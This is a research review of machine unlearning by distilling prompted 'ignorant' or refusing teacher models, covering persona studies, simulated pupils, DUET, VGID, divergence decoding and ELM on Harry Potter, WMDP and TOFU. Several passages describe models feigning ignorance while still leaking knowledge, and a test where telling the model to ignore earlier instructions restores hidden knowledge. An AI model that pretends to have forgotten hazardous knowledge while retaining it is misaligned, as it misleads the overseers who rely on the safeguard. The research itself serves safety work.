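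The sentence about never having heard of the item strongly affected what the personas said about their own knowledge. Without it, they claimed to recognise 14.3% of the favourable real items. With it, in a separate test of 24 real items on two models, they denied knowing the item all 192 times. The ratings changed much less. When the researchers left the sentence out and kept only the cases where the persona denied knowing the item, the gap was 0.391 or 0.467, depending on whether they asked the persona if it knew the item before or after the rating. Both intervals overlap the one for 0.324.

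For items with a bad record, the average gap was close to zero, but the gap ran in opposite directions on different questions. When asked how safe household chemicals were, the personas rated the real ones 0.565 points below their invented twins, despite supposedly never having heard of them. When asked how likely they were to buy from a company, they rated real companies with a bad record 0.631 points above the invented ones. Knowledge of a hazard may matter most when the question is about safety, while in other cases the personas may favor a real name because it seems familiar. This explanation is tentative because the researchers grouped the questions this way only after seeing the average.

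The leak is small compared with the gap of at least 2.8 points between ratings of good and bad items when the model played an expert who could use its knowledge. The study has no human comparison. Someone who had never heard of psyllium husk might still know what a husk is and guess that the product comes from a plant, while "humb" offers no such clue. The researchers acknowledge that some of the 0.324 could therefore be a fair inference from the name.

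### False beliefs that don't survive correction

Novices also believe things that are wrong, and a convincing novice should hold on to a false belief until someone explains the mistake. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested this on school mathematics with seven models. One pupil works out 182 − 125 as 63, by always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger. The prompt gave the model the problem and the pupil's wrong answer, and told it that it believed the answer was correct. A teacher then replied in one of three ways:

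- Targeted feedback explained the pupil's actual mistake.
- Misaligned feedback explained a different mistake that the pupil had not made.
- Generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong and asked the pupil to try again.

Do and colleagues measured how often the model switched to the correct answer after each kind of feedback, and combined the three rates into one score:

$$SFS = F_T - \tfrac{1}{2}(F_M + F_G)$$

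Here $F_T$, $F_M$ and $F_G$ are the rates after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A pupil who changes their answer only when the feedback explains their mistake would score near 1. On arithmetic problems, the largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, switched 96%, 94% and 93% of the time, respectively, for a score of 0.02. No model scored above 0.14 with either prompt.

The models were solving problems again from their own knowledge, as one example shows. The problem was to solve |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution, and the pupil had answered 13. The misaligned feedback said that the pupil shouldn't split up the expression inside the bars. The model replied that it had forgotten an absolute value can never be negative, a fact the teacher hadn't mentioned.

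The test is somewhat unfair because the prompt gave the model only the wrong answer, not the false belief behind it. Do and colleagues partly dealt with this by having the models explain the wrong answer before any feedback. Several of the stronger models gave an explanation that fitted the intended false belief, but still abandoned it when corrected. The researchers also decided for themselves how a good pupil should react, though a real child told to try again will sometimes get the right answer too.

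*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) examined simulated pupils whose prompts did spell out the false belief. One was Raphael, a third-grader who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger and must not learn to borrow. When a teacher asked how many of 325 apples would be left after taking away 30, the model gave the correct answer, 295, instead of Raphael's 315. Xu and colleagues selected conversations that contained such lapses by the model, so the study doesn't measure how common they are.

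They did find that conversation made the errors more likely to recur. When GPT-5.3-chat received only the question that had caused an error in a subtraction lesson, it again gave an answer that didn't fit the pupil's profile 61.7% of the time. When it also received the original conversation, the rate was 88.3%. A test of single questions could therefore make a prompted novice look more ignorant than it would be in use.

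More capable models generally made fewer of these errors, but in the reading tests they were even further from real pupils. This may be because Raphael's profile contains a procedure that a capable model can carry out, while the reading tests' prompt, "a typical 10-11 year old", leaves the model to work out what such a child would find hard. The comparison between models also favours those other than GPT-5.3-chat, because the test cases came from that model's own errors. GPT-5.5 broke the profile slightly more often in conversation when set to high reasoning effort.

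*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the general problem the "competence paradox". According to *StudentSim* (2026), a capable model has learned to reason well and be helpful, and this training overrides the prompt's description of a weaker learner.

### What a faithful copy inherits

A model prompted to play a novice can show too much knowledge, as when Raphael subtracts correctly. The novice it plays can also deny knowing something that still affects its answers, as in the ratings of household chemicals. A student model trained to copy the prompted model will learn both faults.

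If the training succeeds completely, the student answers every question as the prompted teacher did. A perfect copy of the prompted Llama-3.3-70B would score 0.966 on the reading tests without a prompt. Likewise, a perfect copy of the model that Thaker and colleagues told to answer weapons questions wrongly would still score well above the RMU-trained model on hazardous biology. Longer training towards the same target wouldn't help, because the target includes the correct answers the teacher gave despite its prompt.

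Feigned ignorance is harder to notice in a student model than in the prompted teacher it imitates. Suppose that on a question with four options, the teacher gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.90, the right option 0.07 and each wrong option 0.01. A student that matches these probabilities will usually say it doesn't know. But if the questioner rules out that reply, the student will pick the right option 70% of the time, since 0.07 is 70% of the remaining 0.10. Someone who really didn't know would be right 25% of the time. Researchers prefer to train the student on the teacher's whole distribution, which passes on this preference for the right option. Training only on the teacher's most likely answer would leave the preference out of the training data. Tests of the student's outputs can miss it, so some researchers also examine the model's internals for signs of pretended forgetting.

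None of these persona studies trained a student model to copy the prompted persona, so the argument is based only on the training objective. A real student will match its teacher imperfectly, and could leak more or less knowledge than the teacher does.

Developers can also improve the replies a model will imitate before training on them. Do and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini which reactions were acceptable for each kind of feedback, had it write pupils' replies, and discarded those that didn't fit. Training on the rest raised the score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by 0.555 on arithmetic. They discarded only 0.2% of the arithmetic replies, which suggests that a prompted model can play a novice well when told exactly how to react, although GPT-4o-mini also did the checking.

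Another option is to build the training target without a novice prompt. Song, Guo and Lin (2026), in *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B on Python questions, using a target that replaced each correct answer with three plausible wrong ones. Accuracy fell from about 0.75 to below 0.5 as they increased the share of questions to forget from 10% to 40%, while the original model stayed at around 0.85. Song and colleagues say their simulated novices are more convincing than prompted ones, but their only comparison was with the original model without a novice prompt. Other researchers keep the novice prompt and exaggerate its effect when they build the target.

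The choice of teacher may matter as well. The persona studies above used models trained to be chat assistants. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compared seven open models before and after that training. Before it, the models assigned human replies about the same probability as their own, but afterwards they assigned their own replies a much higher probability. A model without chat training might therefore write more realistic text when the prompt attributes it to a novice, though that text could still contain knowledge a novice wouldn't have.

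### When a refusal is enough

Simulating a pupil is in some ways harder than unlearning. A good simulated fifth-grader has to get about 69% of the questions right and make mistakes on the same questions as real children. A model that answered "I don't know" every time would simulate a fifth-grader badly, but it might be what a developer wants from a model that should have forgotten the subject.

Two of the studies gave the model no chance to say it didn't know. Balog and Bakken required an answer to every question, without "I don't know" as an option. The survey study required a number from 1 to 7, but when its personas could reply in words, they denied knowing the item every time. If the aim is to stop a model from explaining how to make a weapon, a leak of a third of a point on a rating scale matters little as long as the model never gives the explanation. A refusal is also simpler to copy,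 because the student model doesn't have to learn which mistakes a beginner would make.

This works only if the teacher reliably refuses. Kim and colleagues told a model that it knew "absolutely nothing" about certain authors, and it often did not refuse. Refusal also protects less when a questioner can insist on a choice between options, because even a weak preference for the right option can then produce the right answer.

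## What is gained by training a model to copy its own prompted answers?

Suppose a developer has an ignorance prompt that works fairly well and wants the same behaviour without the prompt. The plainest way to get it is to train a student, which sees only the question, to reproduce what the prompted teacher would answer:

$$\min_{\theta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\Big[ D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c, x) \,\|\, \pi_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

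Here $D_f$ is the set of questions about the forbidden subject and $c$ is the prompt. Training changes the student's weights $\theta'$ and leaves the teacher's weights $\theta$ fixed.

### The best possible copy

Let $P(y)$ be the probability that the prompted teacher gives to a whole answer $y$, and $Q(y)$ the probability that the student gives to it. Since $\log t \le t - 1$ for every positive $t$,

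$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = -\sum_y P(y) \log \frac{Q(y)}{P(y)} \;\ge\; -\sum_y P(y)\left(\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)} - 1\right) = \sum_y P(y) - \sum_y Q(y) = 0$$

The divergence is zero only when $Q(y) = P(y)$ for every answer, so the objective is at its minimum when the student behaves exactly like the prompted teacher. Any test based only on answers to the training questions would then give both models the same expected score.

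A near-perfect copy can't have a very different average score either. For any score between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the gap between the two models' averages to $\sqrt{D_{KL}/2}$. At a divergence of 0.02, the gap is at most 0.1.

Nothing in this objective rewards the student for appearing to know less than the prompted teacher does. If trained students turn out better in practice, the reason has to be one of these:

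- There is no prompt for a user to override, or for someone who copies the weights to leave out.
- The student may generalise differently. The prompted model reads the instruction before every question, including ones nobody foresaw, while the student has to work out the scope of its ignorance from examples.
- The developer can add a retain objective. On unrelated questions the student can learn from the original model without the prompt, which could undo side effects such as the collapse on HellaSwag that Thaker and colleagues found.
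- The fit is imperfect. Training may stop early, use only part of the teacher's distribution or push the weights too far, and the student could end up more or less ignorant than its teacher.

### How DUET makes the copy

Thaker and colleagues had suggested that a prompted model could write the examples for unlearning training. DUET, the method that Zhong and colleagues published in January 2026, needs no written answers at all, because it trains on the scores behind the teacher's first word. For Harry Potter it works as follows:

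1. The researchers prepare a prefix. They had Claude Sonnet 4 revise candidates until the results on a set of validation questions were stable. The final text is word for word the first sentence of the prefix that Thaker and colleagues used, without the order to tell no one about the unlearning.
2. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, turns the books into 100 factual questions. The researchers add 100 questions on other subjects. Together the questions come to 2,233 tokens, while the books have about 1.44 million.
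3. The original model, with the prefix in front of each question, computes its logits for the first token of an answer. DUET keeps the $K$ tokens with the highest logits, usually 1,000.
4. The student computes its own logits for the same tokens from the question alone.
5. Training adjusts the student's weights to shrink the differences, going through the questions three times.

In the notation used earlier, the objective is

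$$\min_{\theta'} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f \cup D_r} \sum_{v \in C_K(x)} h\big(z_{\theta'}(v \mid x) - z_\theta(v \mid c, x)\big)$$

where $C_K(x)$ is the teacher's top $K$ tokens and $h$ is the Huber loss. In its usual form, $h(d)$ is $d^2/2$ for differences of up to 1 and $|d| - 1/2$ for larger ones. Suppose the prompted teacher gives "Unfortunately" a logit of 20 and "Ron" 14, while the student gives them 12 and 19. The differences are 8 and 5, and the loss is 7.5 + 4.5 = 12. Using $d^2/2$ for every difference would have given 32 + 12.5 = 44.5, most of it from one word. The Huber loss keeps a few extreme logits from dominating the update.

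DUET's Huber loss on raw logits is stricter than KL divergence in one way and looser in another. If a student already matched the teacher, adding 5 to all its logits would raise the Huber loss but leave its probabilities, and therefore the KL divergence, unchanged. But the Huber loss covers only the teacher's top 1,000 tokens, so a student could match all of those logits and still give some probability to a name outside them. The prompted teacher is therefore the only solution to the plain KL objective but one of several to DUET's.

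Zhong and colleagues train on the first token because it tends to determine how the rest of the answer goes. A reply that begins with "Unfortunately" will probably be a refusal, and one that begins with "Ron" has already leaked the answer. Training on one position also takes much less compute than training on every word. Other researchers doubt that a prompted teacher keeps correcting the student later in an answer, and *LEAF-OPD* (2026) measures the strength of the teacher's correction separately for the second half.

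### Harry Potter, teacher beside student

Most tables of unlearning results compare trained methods with each other. Zhong and colleagues also report scores for the prompted teacher on MUSE-Books, in a test of different prefixes. The first three score columns below use ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer, in the same order. Lower is better on the Harry Potter questions and higher is better elsewhere. The researchers wrote the enlarged set of 500 questions themselves.

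| Model | Harry Potter, 100 questions | Harry Potter, 500 questions | Unrelated questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, unchanged | 32.13 | 39.99 | 84.29 | 61.46 |
| Same model with the prefix | 2.18 | 4.52 | 80.09 | 61.46 |
| DUET | 4.27 | 5.98 | 78.33 | 61.45 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 31.02 | 37.75 | 75.32 | 60.48 |
| FLAT | 0.47 | 0.64 | 58.33 | 58.92 |

The prompted model does at least as well as DUET in every column. On the researchers' own summary score, which adds improvements and subtracts losses, the prompted model gets 61.22 and DUET gets 55.90. The researchers describe the well-designed prefix as an upper bound, as the plain objective would lead us to expect.

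DUET looks good next to other trained methods. Refusal fine-tuning, which trains the model to write refusals to the same kind of question, barely changed the model's knowledge of the books. FLAT, which trains on both the unwanted answers and a template refusal, made the model forget more than DUET did but lowered its score on unrelated questions by 26 points.

The student also generalised well. It trained on 100 questions about the books, so at least 400 of the 500 test questions were new to it, yet it scored within 1.5 points of the teacher, which was given the instruction with every question. When Zhong and colleagues told both models to ignore earlier instructions, the teacher recovered most of its knowledge but the student didn't. On this test, training made the model resistant to that instruction but slightly worse in every other respect.

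The prompted model's MMLU score calls for some caution because it equals the unchanged model's to two decimal places, even though the prefix lowered the score on unrelated questions by 4 points. Nearly the same prefix lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on two of the four general tests that Thaker and colleagues ran. The exact tie could be real, but it would also appear if the MMLU test was run without the prefix. The table would then understate both the harm done by the prompt and the student's gain.

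ROUGE-L scores also change with style. One teacher had the prefix "Shorten your answer", which has nothing to do with Harry Potter. Its student's score on the 500 questions still fell from 39.99 to 27.58, probably because a shorter answer shares fewer words with the reference.

### Hazardous knowledge without a teacher to compare

The same comparison isn't possible on WMDP because Zhong and colleagues give no score for the prompted teacher. They used Zephyr-7B and trained separate students for biology and cybersecurity, each on 200 questions.

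| Model | WMDP biology | MMLU (biology student) | WMDP cyber | MMLU (cyber student) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 63.70 | 58.12 | 43.68 | 58.12 |
| Refusal fine-tuning | 64.81 | 60.39 | 40.92 | 60.63 |
| RMU with retain data | 31.89 | 57.18 | 26.93 | 57.81 |
| DUET | 29.40 | 60.63 | 26.60 | 60.65 |

Both DUET students score close to the 25% expected from guessing, and both did better on MMLU than the original model. The MMLU gain probably has little to do with copying a teacher, because refusal fine-tuning produced a gain of the same size.

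Thaker and colleagues provide the nearest substitute for the missing row, since their unchanged model scored almost the same as DUET's. With their prefix, the model still scored 48.7 on biology, and it also did worse than DUET on cybersecurity and MMLU. If DUET's teacher had performed like that, a faithful copy of it could not have fallen to 29.40 on biology.

But the prefixes gave different instructions. Thaker and colleagues told the model to answer weapons questions incorrectly, whereas DUET's cybersecurity teacher was told to refuse every question about computer security with a fixed sentence, not to act ignorant. A teacher that always refuses could well have scored lower than one that has to decide which questions are dangerous. Adding the actual teacher's score to the table would show whether the student surpassed it.

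### Which part of the training matters

Zhong and colleagues credit DUET's advantage over refusal fine-tuning to the richer information in the teacher's logits, but their tests only partly support this. With $K = 1$, the student matches a single logit per question, and its score on the 500 Harry Potter questions still fell to 5.66. Refusal fine-tuning on just the first word of each refusal also trains on one token per question, but the score stayed at 39.03.

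The other 999 logits therefore can't explain why DUET forgets. The cause could be the use of raw logits, training on the teacher's most likely first word instead of one from a prepared refusal, or simply better tuning. The extra logits did protect other knowledge, raising the score on unrelated questions from 63.23 with $K = 1$ to 76.33 with $K = 1{,}000$. With $K = 5{,}000$, that score was 74.59 and forgetting was weaker, at 9.62. The researchers attribute this to noise from unlikely tokens.

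The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, had a much bigger effect:

| Learning rate | Harry Potter, 500 questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 24.76 | 82.82 |
| 0.000003 | 6.12 | 76.33 |
| 0.000007 | 2.76 | 52.83 |

At the lowest rate the student forgets less than its teacher, and at the highest it forgets more. An imperfect fit can produce this kind of extra forgetting. Every Llama student reported by Zhong and colleagues that scored below the teacher's 4.52 on the 500 questions also scored 67.61 or lower on unrelated ones, where the teacher scored 80.09. Older unlearning methods offer the same kind of tradeoff between forgetting and keeping unrelated knowledge.

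More training data did not help. At the usual learning rate, 200 forget questions gave a score of 5.81 and 500 gave 5.51, compared with 4.86 for the original 100. Zhong and colleagues take this as proof of data efficiency. We would also expect this once a student is close to its teacher, since further questions only repeat a target it has nearly reached. The original setup scores 4.86, 5.98 and 6.12 in different tables, so differences of about a point are too small to interpret.

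To train on later words, the researchers had the teacher write an answer and the student match its logits at each position. With the learning rate unchanged, training on full answers produced about the same forgetting as training on one token (6.12 against 4.86), but MMLU fell from 61.52 to 55.86. Training on three tokens produced less forgetting (20.80) until they doubled the learning rate, and then MMLU fell to 55.19. For a teacher that refuses, training on the first word seems to be enough. It would be a poor choice for a teacher playing a novice who gives a plausible wrong explanation, because that answer may begin with the same word as the correct one.

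The choice of prefix mattered more than most of these settings. When the teacher's prefix was only "Don't answer any question related to Harry Potter", the student scored 10.14. With a prefix that prohibited answering any question at all, the student forgot less about the books (25.59) and lost 34 points on unrelated questions. Averaging the logits of three teachers with differently worded prefixes also did worse than using one, at 9.77. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the three teachers favored different first words, so their average gave the student a less clear target.

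The evidence on adding a retain objective is less clear. Removing the Harry Potter prefix from DUET's teacher for unrelated questions should have helped the student, but its score on those questions barely changed (77.82 against 78.33) and its MMLU score fell by over 2 points. Another version used a KL term to keep the student close to the original model on unrelated questions. Its Harry Potter score is 6.16 in one table and 30.33 in another, and the researchers interpret the first result as a loss of usefulness and the second as a sign that forgetting was blocked. The two runs must have differed somehow, perhaps in the weight of the KL term.

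DUET also worked less well on other models. The 500-question score fell from 31.89 to 16.72 on Qwen2.5-3B and from 50.40 to 24.58 on Mistral-7B. Mistral also lost nearly 16 points on unrelated questions. Without the prompted scores for these two models, it is unclear whether the teachers leaked or the students failed to copy them.

### When the question comes with a picture

A prompted teacher can be too weak to be worth copying, as Chen, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual-Noise Guided In-Context Distillation for Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* with models that read images as well as text. They tested the models on MLLMU-Bench, which asks for private details about people, often with a picture of the person.

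Chen and colleagues tried three styles of prompt on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The declarative one told the model to answer as if it had never known the person, much like the Harry Potter prefix. The polite one told it to decline courteously, and the strict one cited content restrictions and policy. ROUGE-L on the open questions, here on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.571 without a prompt, 0.538 with the declarative style, 0.491 with the polite one and 0.458 with the strict one. Many answers still contained private information. They think this is because the picture is a strong enough cue to outweigh a written instruction.

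They therefore changed the picture as well. In their method, VGID, the teacher receives the instruction together with an image of random noise in place of the photograph. The student receives the real photograph and no instruction, and learns to match the teacher's distribution:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \tilde{v}, c, t) \,\|\, \pi_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid v, t)\big) + \beta \, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid v_r, t_r) \,\|\, \pi_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid v_r, t_r)\big)$$

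Here $v$ is the photograph, $\tilde{v}$ is the noise that replaces it and $t$ is the written question. The first term is the plain objective with a changed photograph. The second covers questions $(v_r, t_r)$ about people whose information the model should retain, and uses the original model as the teacher, with the real photograph and no instruction. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two terms.

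Chen and colleagues report scores for each change used at inference and, in a separate table, for a student model trained to copy it. The results below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the material to forget, where lower scores are better.

| Change to the input | Open questions, at inference | Open questions, trained student | Fill-in questions, at inference | Fill-in questions, trained student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
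| None | 0.571 | | 23.91% | |
| Prompt only | 0.462 | 0.421 | 19.56% | 26.09% |
| Noise only | 0.382 | 0.252 | 13.04% | 19.56% |
| Both | 0.109 | 0.200 | 10.42% | 10.86% |

Two of the students leaked less than their teachers on open questions but more on fill-in-the-blank questions. The student with the best teacher did worse than that teacher on open questions and about the same on fill-in-the-blank questions. The spacing of the fill-in scores suggests that the test had fewer than 50 questions, so a 2-point difference would be a single answer. These results don't show a general advantage for training or for prompting. The quality of the teacher affected the scores more than training a student on its answers did.

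Training has an advantage over prompting in VGID that it lacks in the Harry Potter case. The Harry Potter prefix names its subject, so an operator can leave it in front of every question. Noise doesn't identify a subject, so replacing every photograph with it would leave the model unable to see, and replacing only the forbidden photographs would require the operator to recognise them first. The second term in VGID's objective gives the student a way to learn which photographs to treat as noise, so that it behaves as if it couldn't see one person's picture but still describes another's.

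How well this works depends on the model. On open questions about people it should remember, LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 0.496 to 0.441, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B fell from 0.523 to 0.302. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy on fill-in questions about those people also fell, from 16.16% to 1.01%. The student that copied only the prompt dropped by similar amounts on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so the noise can't be the only cause.

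A prompt that works poorly at inference may still be useful for training a student. The declarative style was the weakest of the three at inference, but combined with noise it produced the student with the lowest score on open questions, 0.112, against 0.200 for the strict style. Chen and colleagues still chose the strict style, which they considered the most stable across the measures. The kind of noise also mattered. Replacing the photograph with a plain white image gave 0.420, no better than no noise, and mild graininess had almost no effect. *CUSE* (2026), a later method for such models, trains on answers the student wrote and gives the teacher one context for material to forget and another for material to keep.

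### A teacher without a prompt

The gap between DUET and its teacher might be due to something peculiar to prompts. Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, allow a second look at the question, because they distil a teacher that has no ignorance prompt. Their teacher combines three models:

- The large model $P$, which has seen the material to forget.
- A small model $p$, which has seen it too.
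- A small model $q$, which has seen only the material to keep.

On TOFU, $P$ has 8 billion parameters and the small models have 1 billion each. For every token, the system shifts the large model's logit by the difference between the small ones:

$$\hat{z}(v \mid x) = z_P(v \mid x) + \alpha \, \big[z_q(v \mid x) - z_p(v \mid x)\big]$$

In terms of probabilities, this multiplies $P$ by $(q/p)^\alpha$ and rescales. Suppose the question is about an invented author's father. The large model gives "physician" 0.8 and "teacher" 0.2. The small model that has learned about the author gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the one that hasn't gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The probability of "physician" falls to 0.16 with $\alpha = 1$, and to 0.04 with $\alpha = 1.5$, the value Merchant and Levy preferred for TOFU. Where the small models agree, the large model's probabilities don't change.

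Unlike a prompted model, this teacher gets real ignorance from $q$, which was never trained on the forgotten authors. Another version blocks the $k$ tokens on which the models diverge most.

Running three models for every answer is inconvenient, so Merchant and Levy also trained $P$ to imitate the combined system. They used only the forget set and a KL divergence, with no retain objective. They put the student first in the divergence and the teacher second, the reverse of the plain objective, but the minimum is the same. The results on TOFU with 20 authors to forget were:

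| Model | Overall | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all the authors | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Never trained on the 20 authors | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Three models combined | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Single model distilled from them | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Blocking version, $k = 20$ | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| NPO | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

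Higher is better in every column, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three. The distilled model scores slightly below its teacher on every measure. The gap in usefulness is within the margins of error, but the gap in overall score is not. As with DUET, the distilled model scores higher than the other trained methods but lower than its teacher, so the shortfall isn't limited to prompted teachers.

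The blocking version has the highest overall score, but it isn't the most faithful. Its forgetting score of 0.80 is far above the 0.53 of a model that was never trained on the authors. Merchant and Levy warn about this kind of excess. If someone wants a model to judge a trading strategy as an analyst would have in 2007, an over-corrected model may assign a financial crisis a lower probability than people did at the time.

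The distilled model did slightly better than the three-model systems on a further test, which sampled many answers to each question and checked whether any of them leaked information. It matched the model that had never seen the authors, while the three-model systems only came close. The researchers also found that the training signal from distillation was strongest in the middle layers, where earlier work located factual knowledge. They conclude that distillation does more than patch the output layers. That is a reasonable description of the training signal, but it doesn't tell us what knowledge remains in the weights after training.

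Merchant and Levy themselves doubt that changing the weights is usually necessary. In many practical cases, they argue, it does more harm to a model's usefulness than steering it at inference. Their case for distillation is mostly about cost. If the large model has $N$ parameters, each small one $n$, and training goes through a forget set of $d$ tokens $e$ times, distilling uses less computation once the system has processed more than

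$$I = \frac{3N}{2n} \, e \, d + e \, d$$

tokens. With the TOFU models $N/n$ is 8, so ten passes over the forget set pay for themselves after 130 times its length. For a forget set of 20,000 tokens that is 2.6 million tokens, which a busy service would process quickly and a one-off research project might never reach.

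## Why train on the difference between an expert and a novice?

A student model trained to copy a prompted novice also copies any forbidden knowledge left in the novice's predictions. In Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), Gandikota and colleagues use a different target. They run one model under two prompts. One casts it as an expert in the forbidden subject, and the other casts it as a novice or directs it to something harmless. They then shift the model's ordinary predictions away from the expert's and towards the novice's by a chosen amount, and train the student to match the result. They first posted the method in October 2024 and presented a revised version at NeurIPS in 2025.

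### From Bayes' rule to a target

Let $X$ be a piece of text, $c_+$ the novice prompt and $c_-$ the expert prompt. Imagine finding the text with its prompt cut off and having to guess which of the two came before it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each prompt $c$:

$$P(c \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid c)\,P(c)}{P(X)}$$

A language model can compute $P(X \mid c)$ directly, since this is the probability it gives to the text after the prompt. Dividing the rule for the novice by the rule for the expert removes $P(X)$:

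$$\frac{P(c_+ \mid X)}{P(c_- \mid X)} = \frac{P(X \mid c_+)}{P(X \mid c_-)} \cdot \frac{P(c_+)}{P(c_-)}$$

The last fraction is the same for every text, so it disappears once we rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. ELM multiplies the original probability of the text by the remaining ratio, raised to a power $\eta$:

$$P^*(X) \propto P(X) \left( \frac{P(X \mid c_+)}{P(X \mid c_-)} \right)^{\eta}$$

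Probability shifts from text that is more typical of the expert to text that is more typical of the novice, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the shift.

Gandikota and colleagues call the model an "introspective classifier" because it sorts its own text into classes. The method only compares how probable the same words are after two different prompts, without asking the model what it knows, so it needs less self-knowledge than the name suggests.

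Applied to one token at a time, the formula becomes a sum of logits:

$$z^*(v) = z(v) + \eta \, \big[ z(v \mid c_+) - z(v \mid c_-) \big]$$

Merchant and Levy's divergence decoding has the same form as ELM, but it takes the difference between two small models, one of which was never trained on the material to be forgotten. ELM takes both sides of the difference from a model that was trained on that material, so it depends on the two prompts producing different predictions.

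Copying a prompted novice is a special case of this formula. If we leave out the expert prompt, the denominator becomes $P(X)$, and with $\eta = 1$ the target is $P(X \mid c_+)$, the prompted novice's distribution. ELM differs by comparing the novice with an expert and by raising $\eta$.

The harmless side can be an expert in another subject instead of a novice. The project page by Gandikota and colleagues gives "novice in bioweapons" and "expert in biology" as examples of $c_+$, with "expert in bioweapons" as $c_-$. Comparing two experts should cancel out most of the difference in how competent they sound and leave the difference in subject, while comparing a novice with an expert leaves both differences.

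### Three possible words

This example uses the unfinished sentence "Scurvy is caused by a lack of vitamin" and assumes that only C, D or K can come next. The numbers in the first three rows are invented, and the rest are calculated from them.

| | C (correct) | D | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| With the expert prompt | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| With the novice prompt | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
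| Novice divided by expert | 0.56 | 4.38 | 7.50 |
| Target, $\eta = 1$ | 0.301 | 0.445 | 0.254 |
| Target, $\eta = 5$ | 0.00003 | 0.168 | 0.831 |

The prompted novice gives the correct answer half the time, and a perfect copy of it would too. For $\eta = 1$, we multiply the three answers' starting probabilities (0.80, 0.15 and 0.05) by their novice-to-expert ratios (0.56, 4.38 and 7.50) and rescale, which lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.80 to about 0.30. At $\eta = 5$, the correct answer almost never appears.

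At $\eta = 5$ the most likely answer is K, although the model prompted as a novice gives D more than twice the probability of K. This is because switching from the expert prompt to the novice prompt raises K's probability by the largest factor. ELM therefore exaggerates how the novice differs from the expert instead of copying the novice.

Training on the difference could work even though models are poor at playing people who know less than they do. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the right one has a probability of 0.90 in the original model, 0.90 with the expert prompt and 0.89 with the novice prompt. A model trained to imitate this novice would forget almost nothing. But the formula needs only a consistent difference in the right direction, and with $\eta = 50$ it lowers the right answer's probability to about 4%.

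The novice prompt also has to make the right answer less likely relative to the others. If the two prompts produce the same predictions, the target equals the original model at any value of $\eta$. If the novice prompt makes a correct answer more likely, perhaps because beginners repeat well-known facts, a large $\eta$ makes the model more certain of it. The formula also amplifies every other difference the two prompts produce, including tone, spelling and how often a beginner apologises.

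### What a strength of 500 implies

Gandikota and colleagues chose $\eta = 500$ after testing a range of values. Lower values weakened the forgetting and had less effect on general test scores.

With $\eta = 500$ in the scurvy example, the target makes K more than $10^{116}$ times as likely as D, so K gets practically all of the probability. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the most likely token could be one that makes no sense in the sentence. Suppose a fourth token has an original probability of one in a trillion, but the novice prompt makes it 8 times as likely as the expert prompt does. The target would make it about 2,000 times as likely as K. At this strength the original probabilities hardly matter, and the target at each position puts nearly all of the probability on the token with the highest novice-to-expert ratio. For rare tokens, that ratio compares two tiny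 numbers and may be mostly noise.

This follows from the formula as printed. If the training code considered only tokens with a reasonable original probability, or capped the shift, the target would be milder and 500 would be much less extreme than it appears. Gandikota and colleagues say that the trained model's text sometimes lacks coherent meaning, and suspect that their change to the probabilities is too aggressive in some cases.

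### How the training works

ELM adds three losses together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{erase} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{retain} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{fluency}$$

The erase loss applies to text about the forbidden subject. For WMDP, Gandikota and colleagues used 5,000 passages on biology and 1,000 on cybersecurity, each up to 700 characters long. The original model reads a passage with the prompts to produce the target, and the student reads it without them. The loss is the cross-entropy between the target $P^*$ and the student's distribution $Q$, which is closely related to the KL divergence:

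$$-\sum_v P^*(v) \log Q(v) = -\sum_v P^*(v) \log P^*(v) + D_{KL}(P^* \,\|\, Q)$$

The first term on the right doesn't involve the student, so training can't change it. Minimising the cross-entropy is therefore the same as minimising the KL divergence, and ELM is still a form of distillation.

The retain loss applies to other text, where the target is the original model's own prediction with no prompt and no shift.

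The fluency loss deals with what the student writes when someone asks about the erased subject. Gandikota and colleagues found that smaller models needed it to produce readable text. They made the training examples as follows:

1. They took a prompt from the harmful material.
2. They added a stock reply, a paraphrase of a line that calls the subject harmful and proposes a more fun topic.
3. They had the original model continue from there, using the formula to choose each token.
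4. They gave the student the whole sequence and trained it only on the newly generated part.

This step fits poorly with the stated aim of having the model behave as if it had never met the concept. Someone who has never heard of a virus can't know that it is dangerous to discuss. The stock reply teaches the student to recognise the subject and avoid it, which is closer to refusal than to ignorance. Gandikota and colleagues note that a developer could choose a different behaviour by rewriting the reply.

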